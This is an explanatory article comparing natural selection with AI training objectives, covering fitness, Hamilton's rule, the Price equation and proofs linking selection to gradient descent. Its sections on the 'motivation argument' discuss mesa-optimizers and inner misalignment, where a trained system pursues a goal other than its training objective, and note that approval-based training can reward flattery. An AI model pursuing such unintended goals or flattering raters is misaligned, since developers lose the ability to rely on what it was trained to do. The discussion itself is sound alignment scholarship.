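# Evolution as a training objective: how far natural selection resembles machine learning

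## What is being compared when AI training is likened to evolution?

Evolution by natural selection and the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) system both turn something simple into something complicated through repetition, without anyone specifying how the result should work. Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Over hundreds of millions of years, it produced nervous systems and, in one lineage, people who can do mathematics and write laws. A present-day AI system starts as a very large set of random numbers. A training program repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers in whatever direction improves a score, and the trained system can hold a conversation and write software.

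People have drawn two conclusions from the resemblance. One is that if a process as crude as natural selection could produce general intelligence, AI training should be able to do so too. The other is that a trained AI system may not want what its developers trained it for, just as few people organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible, even though natural selection favoured only reproduction.

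### Natural selection

Natural selection is usually summarized as three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). The list goes back to Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), and Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin's 1970 version requires that fitness itself, meaning a type's expected contribution to the next generation, be heritable. His 1985 version, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces, requires only that offspring resemble their parents in their traits.

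An experiment that Lewontin describes shows that natural selection needs very little, and that nothing involved has to have a goal. Spiegelman and his colleagues put the building blocks of RNA into a test tube with a copying enzyme and a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced variants. In the presence of a substance that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number, and a resistant mutant took 2.0. A tube that started with one molecule of each would hold about a thousand of the original and well over a million of the mutant after 41 minutes, as long as supplies lasted. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

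Lewontin stresses that the conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, or even scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. This generality is one reason people look for the same process outside biology.

### AI training

Most of the recent debate is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The weights start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Developers then usually train the model in three stages, each with its own training objective, the number that the process raises or lowers.

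Pretraining comes first and is the largest stage. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and score its predictions. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that in fact came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*: close to 0 when *p* was close to 1, about 0.7 when *p* was one half, and 4.6 when *p* was one in a hundred. Gradient descent, the standard method, works out for every weight which way a small change would lower the average loss, and moves all of them a small step that way:

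new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

It then repeats the calculation on the next batch of text. The objective is broad because many skills help to meet it and it does not specify which to use. Arithmetic helps predict the answer to a sum, and some understanding of motives helps predict what a character in a novel will do.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole training run for an open model with 32 billion weights. The model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained in shorter phases on selected material such as mathematics and code, and on long documents. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

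A model fresh from pretraining has a great deal of knowledge but very little ability to use it on request, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training. So developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then train it on judgements of its responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure for this second step. The model writes several responses to the same request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developers then adjust the first model until its responses score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward models, notes that developers now also use AI judges, and models that criticise their own answers against written principles.

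The third stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and here a program assigns the reward, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running the model's code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this the major new stage of 2025 and observed that models spontaneously began to break problems into intermediate steps. At that time it was used mainly for mathematics and code, as Raschka noted in *The State Of LLMs 2025*.

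Developers don't always follow this sequence. *What Broke & Why* says that those who want a model for reasoning or for work as an agent often skip the training on judgements. The balance between stages also varies. Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on pretraining and its follow-up phases and about nine on everything later. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, says that at the large laboratories reinforcement learning used computing power originally meant for pretraining. This last stage can strengthen only the attempts that a model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* points out, and natural selection likewise can favour only the variants that arise.

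### The outer loop and the inner loop

Natural selection produced animals that learn, as well as animals with good fixed habits. For example, a small mammal might be born on a hillside where the berries grow in different places each year. It cannot know at birth where this year's berries are, so it wanders about tasting things, returns to the spots where it found something sweet, and gives up on the bare ones. By autumn it forages well. This learning within a lifetime is the inner loop. The animal's genes don't record what it learned about the hillside, so its young must start again.

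Its young do inherit the traits that govern how they learn. One animal gives up on an empty bush after one visit, another after ten, and some are drawn to sweetness more strongly than others. Where such differences are heritable and affect how many young an animal raises, these traits change over the generations. This slow process is the outer loop. It shapes how animals learn, but each animal still has to learn for itself which bushes have berries.

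The two loops use different signals. The outer loop, evolution, depends on how many offspring survive, which no animal can count while it is choosing between two bushes to feed from. The inner loop, learning within a lifetime, depends on sweetness, hunger and pain. Genes build in these signals, and both biologists and AI researchers treat them as innate rewards.

AI training also has layers, but they can be matched to these in more than one way. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compare evolution with gradient descent. Both are searches that can produce something that itself searches, such as a brain, or a network that compares possible plans and picks those that score well by some criterion of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how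 humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), instead matches the genome with the code that engineers write and a lifetime of learning with the training run, so the engineers take the place of evolution.

| In evolution | If a training run corresponds to evolution | If a training run corresponds to a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (outer loop) | Gradient descent | Engineers revising the training code |
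| Fitness | Loss or reward | The engineers' judgement of the result |
| Genome | Weights | Training code |
| Within-lifetime learning (inner loop) | What the finished model works out during a task | The training run |
| Innate reward | No agreed counterpart | Loss or reward |

Researchers disagree about which column to use, and the choice affects their forecasts about AI. The middle column pairs loss with fitness, while the right-hand column pairs it with sweetness. One forecast, based on the middle column, is that AI abilities will suddenly shoot up, as human abilities did once civilisation began. Quintin Pope objects to this forecast in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the human jump had causes specific to evolution.

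Neither column is exact. Gradient descent usually adjusts one model, which has no offspring and belongs to no population. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, still offer a fairly literal reading, in which the random starting weights are a pool of variation and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones. They add that this happens only once, since nothing creates new variation on top of what the network has already learned.

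### The two arguments

The capability argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection produced human general intelligence, and did so without foresight.
2. It worked by a broad criterion. Many skills help an organism to leave descendants, and the criterion does not say which.
3. AI training also applies broad objectives, and developers can put a great deal of search behind them.
4. If a broad objective and enough search produced general intelligence once, they can do so again in another medium.
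5. Therefore AI training can produce general intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and in particular on the word "enough". Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two older forms of the argument, which differ on what counts as enough. In the argument from problem difficulty, the success of a blind process shows that the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could rerun something like evolution itself once computers are fast enough. Both forms assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, by which Shulman and Bostrom mean that a smooth path of small improvements led from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and that the same would happen on most planets with life. The version above keeps the second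 form's idea of a search but uses gradient descent to carry it out.

The motivation argument starts from the same history.

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness.
2. It produced human beings, who pursue goals.
3. Human beings do not pursue inclusive fitness as such. Some decide to have no children.
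4. AI training favours whatever improves the score on the training objective, and it too may produce systems that pursue goals.
5. Therefore such a system may pursue something other than its training objective.

The outcome in the last line is inner misalignment. It differs from choosing a bad objective because it can occur even when the developers chose the right one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary program that learns to navigate mazes. The program scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, so training doesn't favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the program may head for the door or, just as skilfully, for the furniture.

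The argument concludes only that this may happen, and the human case alone supports little more than that. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent a proof that such a thing can exist, but said they did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. One can accept either of the two arguments and reject the other, although the second matters much more if the first is right.

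### From Turing to the alignment literature

The comparison is about as old as the field. In the paper that proposed the imitation game, Turing (1950) suggested that programmers write a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped the child's mind would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. His proposal therefore included both loops, in the arrangement Byrnes would later defend, with education corresponding to the lifetime.

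Turing also expected his method to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a random mutation to fix it. He thought the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, an observation that still applies.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec used the comparison to argue that machine intelligence was feasible. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) reasoned that if nature has built a thing, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before any engineer managed it. Octopuses and birds strengthened his case, because their intelligence had evolved separately from that of mammals. He thought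 machines lacked the necessary computing power, estimating that those of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. He believed electronics could close the gap in ten years, a prediction that proved far too early. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises, which Shulman and Bostrom quote: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, then people probably can too, before long.

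All of these writers were asking whether machines could become intelligent. What such machines would pursue became a prominent question in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Discussions of humans and evolution in that literature had already produced the term "optimization daemons" for unplanned search processes inside a trained system. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues replaced the term with their own vocabulary because they thought it misleadingly suggested something human-like. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the motivation argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

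## Does natural selection have an objective?

The motivation argument assumes that natural selection favoured one thing, inclusive fitness, and that people pursue other things. Developers write a training objective as a formula. Nobody wrote one for evolution, but biologists have argued since the 1930s over whether selection behaves as if it had an objective.

### What fitness counts

The writer Kaj Sotala gives an example in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Light-coloured moths in a sooty city have 300 offspring each, of which 1 per cent live to breed, so their fitness is 3. A gene variant for dark colouring raises survival to 1.33 per cent and fitness to 4. If the two kinds start in equal numbers and offspring always inherit their parents' colour, dark moths make up 88 per cent of the population after seven generations. Whether a variant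 spreads depends on how its fitness compares with its rivals', so the dark variant would shrink as a share of the population against a rival with a fitness of 5. Biologists therefore often use relative fitness, which divides a type's fitness by the population average. With equal numbers of light and dark moths, the average is 3.5 and the relative fitnesses are 0.86 and 1.14.

These figures count individuals that inherit a trait, not DNA molecules. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. DNA takes up very little of an animal's resources, so an animal could easily keep several spare copies of its genome in every cell. If selection favored having more DNA molecules, it should have filled bodies with spare genomes. It has not, because spare copies in a cell do not help produce more animals that make spare copies. Human red blood cells even discard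 their DNA. Transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome and pass to offspring along with the rest, are a partial exception.

The distinction affects the motivation argument, because a person who has never heard of DNA can still want children who take after them, which is close to what selection favours.

A trait can also spread because its bearers help their relatives, who are more likely than strangers to have inherited it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton built this into the definition of fitness in 1964. Birch (2017) explains how to calculate this "inclusive fitness" in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. The calculation starts with the number of offspring an individual produces and removes the effects of help or harm from others. It then adds the effects of the individual's own behaviour on the number of offspring others produce, each multiplied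 by relatedness (*r*), which is one half for a parent and child and one eighth for first cousins.

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a gene for helping spreads:

*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and *c* is the number the helper loses by giving it. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) derives the rule by asking whether carriers of the gene have more offspring than non-carriers. A carrier loses *c* offspring by helping. But its relatives tend to be carriers too, to the degree *r*, and their help adds *b* offspring. Carriers therefore have more offspring than non-carriers when *rb* − *c* is above zero.

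Red squirrels in the Yukon live alone and defend their territories, but *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports that five females adopted an orphan, each time a relative, in 19 years and 2,230 litters. One of these females had four young of her own. In the researchers' model, adding the orphan lowered each one's chance of surviving to spring from about 0.247 to 0.212, a loss of 0.035. A mother's relatedness to her young is one half, so *c* was 4 × 0.035 × 0.5 = 0.070. The orphan gained a 0.212 chance of survival, and genetic tests put its relatedness to the female at 0.368, so *rb* was 0.368 × 0.212 = 0.078. The adoption therefore produced a net gain of 0.008, but adopting a second orphan would have produced a net loss.

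The margin is thin. The relatedness estimate had a standard error of 0.158, and the same sum is negative if relatedness is set to 0.25, the minimum that the family tree supports. The pattern across cases is more persuasive than this single case. In both instances where a related female was nursing nearby and did not adopt, the calculation showed that she would have lost more than she gained by adopting.

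One weakness of inclusive fitness as a candidate objective is that it does not always have a definite value. If two worker ants together rear a larva that neither could rear alone, there is no single right way to divide the credit between them. Birch accepts the critics' point that inclusive fitness makes sense only if the effects of different helpers simply add up, but argues that they roughly do when selection is weak. One version of Hamilton's rule avoids the problem by defining the benefit *b* and the cost *c* statistically. It then holds in any population, but only because it redescribes a change that has already taken place. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found that the statistical cost can also differ from the cost that an experiment would measure.

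### Does selection maximise fitness?

The best-known reason for thinking so is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. For separate generations it reads:

increase in average fitness due to selection = genetic variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

The variance measures how widely individuals differ in fitness. The theorem uses only the additive part, which comes from the average effect of each gene. For equal numbers of light and dark moths, the variance is 0.25 and the average fitness 3.5, so the theorem gives an increase of 0.07. The average does rise to 3.57 in the next generation. Since a variance cannot be negative, fitness seems bound to rise as long as heritable differences remain. Hamilton appealed to this idea when he proposed inclusive fitness as the quantity that selection maximises, according to *Evolutionarily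 stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*.

But selection alone can make average fitness fall. Sotala retells a textbook example in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. A trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, so it helps the plant only by capturing light from other plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bush surrounded by bushes has a fitness of 3, that every plant loses 0.2 each time the share of trees rises by 10 percentage points, and that a tree's fitness is always 1 higher than a bush's.

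| | Share of trees | Fitness of a bush | Fitness of a tree | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Second generation, if shade had not increased | 60% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Second generation, with the added shade | 60% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Trees become more common because they leave three offspring for every two that bushes leave. Eventually only trees remain, and their fitness is 2, whereas a population of only bushes had a fitness of 3. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that the fitness of a type depends on how common it and its rivals are.

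Fisher's theorem correctly predicts the middle row of the table, since a variance of 0.25 divided by 2.5 is 0.1. In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher had meant only this part of the change, and had assigned the rest to "deterioration of the environment". *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) restores the missing terms to get the total change.

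Gardner thinks the partial result is more useful because it shows that the population is heading towards trees, even though every plant would do better among bushes. Individual plants look designed to maximise their own fitness, but nothing maximises the average. Birch objects in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that selection also caused the extra shade, by making trees more common. Crediting selection with the gain of 0.1 and the environment with the loss of 0.2 is then an accounting choice. Birch seems right about this, but the two disagree less than it may appear, since neither believes that selection must raise a population's average fitness.

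Students of animal behaviour seldom need that belief. They assume that each animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, and Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project set out to prove when that assumption is justified. Grafen adapted economists' models of rational choice, which specify a set of available strategies and a quantity to be maximised. He proved, among other things, that if every individual follows the best available strategy, selection has no differences to act on and no available alternative would spread. If individuals differ in how well they do, genes associated with doing better become more common. The first proofs assumed that there was no mutation, that all individuals faced the same problem, and that nobody's fitness depended on what others did. A later version allows for social behaviour by replacing an individual's own offspring with inclusive fitness, but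 it still excludes frequency dependence, so it does not cover the trees.

Even within those assumptions, a population in which everyone is doing the best they can may not stay that way. One copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause severe anaemia. Imagine a malarial region where every person has exactly one copy. All of them have the best available genetic constitution, so by Grafen's criteria there is no scope for selection. Yet on average a quarter of their children will inherit two copies and another quarter none. Conversely, real populations settle at a stable mixture in which some children are always born ill. Grafen himself has pointed out such cases, and Birch concludes from them that the proofs do not establish where a population will stop evolving. A more recent paper in the project, *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, extends the mathematics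 to fluctuating populations but does not give an explicit result about maximisation.

The philosopher Samir Okasha reached a similar verdict in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha found no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Biologists who want to treat a trait as optimal must support this with evidence about that trait. Okasha also argues that it is usually harmless to say a cactus has spines in order to keep off grazing animals, because the spines did evolve for that effect, but that describing natural selection itself as an agent with a goal often leads to confusion. AI researchers describe it this way when they write that evolution "wanted" descendants and "failed" to get people to want them too.

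In theory, natural selection can produce optimal traits under certain conditions. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that stops temporarily wherever genetic details hold it up, and reaches its last stop only after mutations have removed these obstacles. As Birch notes, reaching the last stop requires an environment that stays the same for long enough, and many do not. Chance also interferes, because individuals die or thrive for reasons unrelated to their genes. The resulting random changes in a population, called drift, can eliminate a useful variant while it is still rare. By a standard approximation, a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has about a 98 per cent chance of disappearing.

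Still, assuming optimality has served biologists well as a research method. They work out what the best design would be, compare it with the animal, and treat a mismatch as a sign that they have misunderstood something about how the animal lives. Gardner defends the assumption on these grounds. The method's success is good evidence that many traits come close to maximising fitness under local conditions, but the motivation argument is often taken to assume more than that.

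### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala goes further and denies that fitness is the target. A breeder who likes pale moths might own 100, of which 36 are light, 48 intermediate and 16 dark. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The share of the gene variant for lightness rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If each breeding moth contributes a hundred sperm or eggs, that variant has a fitness of 45, and the variant for darkness has a fitness of 32.5. Sotala argues that it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures measure the strength of that selection.

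The equations stay the same if birds do the selecting. In England, birds once spared light moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the trees, then light ones again after the air cleared. Some bacteria cycle between traits without any outside change. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills off its competitors. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and strains that have dropped it take over. The antidote then wastes energy too, and once no strain has it, the toxin becomes useful again. On Sotala's account, selection has had a succession of different targets, and "fitness" is a single name for all of them. If so, people have no reason to want fitness itself. We would expect them to want the particular things that selection favoured, such as their children's survival, and mostly they do. An AI system trained on one unchanging criterion ought to stick to it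 more faithfully than people stuck to fitness.

In the breeding example, however, the breeder's taste determined which colour was fit. In the wild, a colour spreads because it leaves more survivors. When the soot cleared, the favoured colour changed for the same reason it had changed before. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what selection favours than any list of colours.

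Shifting targets are also common in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak opponents earns reward early in such training, but earns nothing once later versions have learned to counter it. The toxin rises and falls for much the same reason. Sotala could reply that the program received a signal for winning throughout, while no animal has ever received its number of descendants as a signal. That difference is real, but it concerns how the criterion reaches the learner, and it would remain even if the environment never changed.

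### A minimum to be met

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who design evolutionary algorithms, question whether natural selection maximises a score at all. In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), they proposed that evolution imposes a minimum requirement, to survive and reproduce, which the ancestors of every living organism met. On this view, evolution accumulates different ways of meeting that requirement. They built the idea into a search method that rewards any new behaviour that meets a minimum requirement, and tested it on two maze-navigation tasks. It found solutions more consistently than a conventional search that rewarded progress towards the goal.

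In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) describes a form of selection that does not even require reproduction. It requires only that a system varies at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that a state tends to last about as long as the ones just before it. Such a system will spend most of its time in long-lasting states, although nothing directs it toward them. Natural selection in a population is then a special case, in which traits last by passing to offspring.

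Fitness works much like a pass mark across the whole of life, but much like a score between close competitors. Bacteria and oak trees both meet the minimum, and it makes little sense to ask which has the higher score. Within a species, a variety can meet the minimum and still be outcompeted. Both kinds of moth in Sotala's city more than replace themselves, yet the light ones' share of the population falls to an eighth in seven generations. Where food or space is limited, the minimum also rises as rivals improve.

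This counts against the capability argument. If any way of surviving meets the criterion, intelligence is not required, and most lineages have lasted without much of it.

### How broad is the criterion?

Fitness is broad in the sense that the capability argument depends on, whether it is a score or a minimum to be met. AI training objectives vary in breadth, and they also differ from fitness in other ways.

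| | Fitness | Next-word prediction | Human approval | Checkable task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which skills serve it? | Any that affect survival, mating or the care of kin | Any that help to predict text | Any that make raters prefer an answer | Those that solve tasks a program can check |
| How often does feedback come? | Through births and deaths, over generations | At every token | Usually once per response | Usually once per attempt |
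| Does it stay fixed? | The criterion does; the traits that meet it change | The formula does; the mix of text changes | Only until developers collect new judgements | The check usually does; the set of tasks changes |
| Did anyone choose it? | No | Yes, as a means to other abilities | Yes, with raters supplying the judgements | Yes, task by task |

Fitness is the broadest of the four, but much of what it rewards has nothing to do with minds. A thicker shell or a better immune system counts as much as a better memory if it saves as many offspring. Prediction is narrower because it rewards only what shows in text, but people write about nearly everything they do, so a large share of what it rewards is knowledge or reasoning of some kind. Approval also rewards a wide range of skills, including flattery if raters like it. Flattery has no effect on a program that checks sums, but this kind of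 scoring covers only work that someone can write a program to check.

A language model's training provides far more feedback than an animal's life does. Olmo 3 received trillions of separate error signals in pretraining, while a squirrel leaves a handful of surviving young in its whole life, and some of those survive by luck.

Developers choose a model's training objective, so they can choose badly. They may reward answers that people approve of when they wanted honest ones, then notice the mistake and change the reward. In natural selection, there is nobody to make such a mistake or correct it. When writers describe childless people as a failure of evolution to get what it wanted, they are comparing human behaviour with a standard that nobody set.

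## Is natural selection a form of gradient ascent?

Under simple conditions, natural selection moves the average value of a trait up the fitness gradient, even though nobody has set a goal, and moves it further when the trait varies more. Gradient ascent changes the weights of a neural network in nearly the same way, and there are proofs that the two processes coincide in a limiting case. However, the proofs rely on assumptions that don't hold for most organisms, and they cover only how genes or weights change, not what those genes or weights do.

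### The Price equation

Most of these comparisons start from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population and has the trait value *zᵢ*. Its relative fitness is *wᵢ*, so its offspring make up a share *wᵢqᵢ* of the next generation. These offspring may differ from their parents, by Δ*zᵢ* on average. The mean trait is therefore Σ *qᵢzᵢ* in the first generation and Σ *wᵢqᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*) in the second. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the mean:

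Δ*z̄* = Σ *qᵢ*(*wᵢ* − 1)*zᵢ* + Σ *qᵢwᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*

Relative fitness averages 1, so the first sum is the covariance between fitness and the trait, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The second sum is the average difference between offspring and parents, with fitter parents counting for more. That is the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

In the earlier moth example, light and dark moths are equally common and have relative fitnesses of 0.86 and 1.14 respectively. If a dark moth scores 1 and a light one 0, the mean score is the share of dark moths. The covariance between fitness and score is 0.071, and the second term is zero because offspring always inherit their parents' colour, so the dark share rises from 50 to 57.1 per cent. If a tenth of the dark moths' offspring were light, the second term would be −0.057 and the dark share would rise only to 51.4 per cent.

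Frank (2025) stresses in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the Price equation holds in any population because it only describes change. It does not explain why some types leave more offspring.

### From covariance to slope

A covariance always equals a slope multiplied by a variance:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = slope of fitness on the trait × variance of the trait

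The slope is that of the best-fit straight line of fitness against the trait. For the moths, the slope is 0.286 and the variance is 0.25, so their product is again 0.071. If every moth were the same colour, the variance would be zero, and selection could not change the average colour, however strongly colour affected fitness.

In the 1970s, Russell Lande gave this result the form that biologists use for many traits at once:

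Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ ln *W̄*

Here *W̄* is the population's average fitness, and ∇ ln *W̄* lists how fast its logarithm changes with each trait's mean. *G* is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. The covariances matter because genes often affect several traits. If the genes that lengthen an animal's legs also lengthen its arms, selection for long legs will lengthen both. The equation assumes that the traits follow a bell curve.

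Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". Each step of gradient ascent adds a slope multiplied by a step size, and in Lande's equation *G* takes the place of the step size. The two methods differ in where they measure the slope. Suppose log-fitness is −(*z* − 5)²/2, which peaks at a trait value of 5, and offspring inherit their parents' value exactly. The trait has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5.

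- A gradient step uses the slope at the mean, which is 5 − 3 = 2. With a step size of 0.5, the mean moves by 1.0.
- Lande's equation uses the slope for the whole population. For a bell curve with variance *V*, this is (5 − 3)/(1 + *V*), or 1.333 here. Multiplied by the variance of 0.5, it moves the mean by 0.667.

Selection moves the mean less than a gradient step does because the individuals that leave the most offspring are already closer to the peak, where the slope is gentler. In a population with a variance of only 0.01, everyone is on nearly the same part of the slope, and Lande's equation gives a move of 0.0198, close to the 0.02 given by a gradient step of size 0.01.

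Selection also uses up the variance that it works on. If mutation adds no new variation, the two methods drift apart over the generations:

| Generation | Mean under selection | Variance left | Mean under gradient ascent, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.20 | 0.20 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 0.08 | 5.00 |

### A common form for selection and learning

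Frank argues that the same split describes most learning algorithms. The "force-metric-bias law" reads:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

The symbol *θ* stands for the parameters, which can be a population's average traits or a network's weights.

| Term | What it does | In natural selection | In training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, force | Pushes each parameter towards better performance | Slope of fitness on each trait | Gradient |
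| *M*, metric | Sets how far a given push moves each parameter | Variances and covariances of the traits | Step size, sometimes separate for each weight |
| *b*, bias | Adds change from other sources | Differences between parents and offspring | Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps |
| *ξ*, noise | Adds random change that averages zero | Chance in births and deaths | Chance in which examples come up |

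Different algorithms define these terms differently. Newton's method, for instance, sets *M* from the curvature of the landscape, so it takes short steps where the slope changes quickly. In the example above, it would reach the peak in one step.

Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, also fits the law. This breadth limits what the law can establish. Frank presents it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer objects that the law can be used to sort an optimiser's parts under four headings, but not to determine whether an evolving population would ever behave like that optimiser. The objection is sound, because two processes can share a mathematical form and still differ in everything the form leaves unspecified.

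### Proofs that mutation and selection follow the gradient

A stronger claim needs a specific procedure. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed one that uses a single network. It adds a small random number to every weight and measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, the mutation stays. If the loss has risen by Δ*U*, the mutation stays with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), so a larger *β* means stricter selection. When the mutations are very small, with variance *σ*², the weights change on average at this rate:

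−(*βσ*²/2) × gradient of the loss

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2, plus random noise in each individual run. Under the strictest rule, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The proof does not require a population. In simulations, the match also held for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

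Accepted mutations follow the gradient only on average. In a network with a million weights, a typical mutation has a length of about 1,000*σ*. Under the strictest rule, an accepted mutation moves the network only about 0.8*σ* along the gradient, so nearly all of the movement in any one step is random.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population genetics model in which organisms carry one copy of each gene, selection is strong, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.) The corresponding algorithm tries random changes of limited size and keeps the best. As the number of tries grows without limit and the maximum size of a change shrinks towards zero, the best change converges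 on the step that gradient descent would take, provided that the loss is smooth and its slope is not zero.

The condition of unlimited tries is demanding because a random change to many parameters rarely points close to the gradient. By a formula from Kucharavy and colleagues, a random change to two parameters has a 25 per cent chance of pointing within 45 degrees of the gradient. With ten parameters the chance is about 0.75 per cent, and with a hundred it is less than one in ten quadrillion. Language models have billions of parameters. A lineage can improve without following the gradient this closely, because about half of all tiny changes help, but each helps far less than a gradient step of the same length.

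Grimmer considers the result of Whitelam's group mathematically sound but "scientifically inert" for biologists, because its acceptance rule comes from physics. *Direct From Darwin* starts instead from a population of asexual organisms with continuous genes, blind mutation, and fitness that does not depend on rivals. Consider a group within this population whose genes follow a narrow bell curve. Each generation, its mean moves by its variance multiplied by the slope of log-fitness. Mutation meanwhile widens the curve by *μ*², and after enough generations the group is too spread out for the formula to hold. The simulation therefore keeps narrowing its attention to a randomly chosen part of the group. The mean of that part differs by chance from the mean of the whole, so an accurate simulation has to add noise of exactly the right size:

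variance of the noise = *μ*² − (new variance − old variance)

Suppose the group's variance is 0.01, as in the second case above, and mutation adds 0.002 in a generation. Keeping the variance at 0.01 then requires noise with a variance of 0.002, or a typical jump of 0.045, while selection contributes only 0.02.

With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent and several versions of Newton's method faithfully simulate an evolving lineage. Grimmer found that Adam, a widely used optimiser, also needs a change to its momentum term. Grimmer's proof, unlike the other two, lets the environment vary between generations, much as each batch of training text differs from the last.

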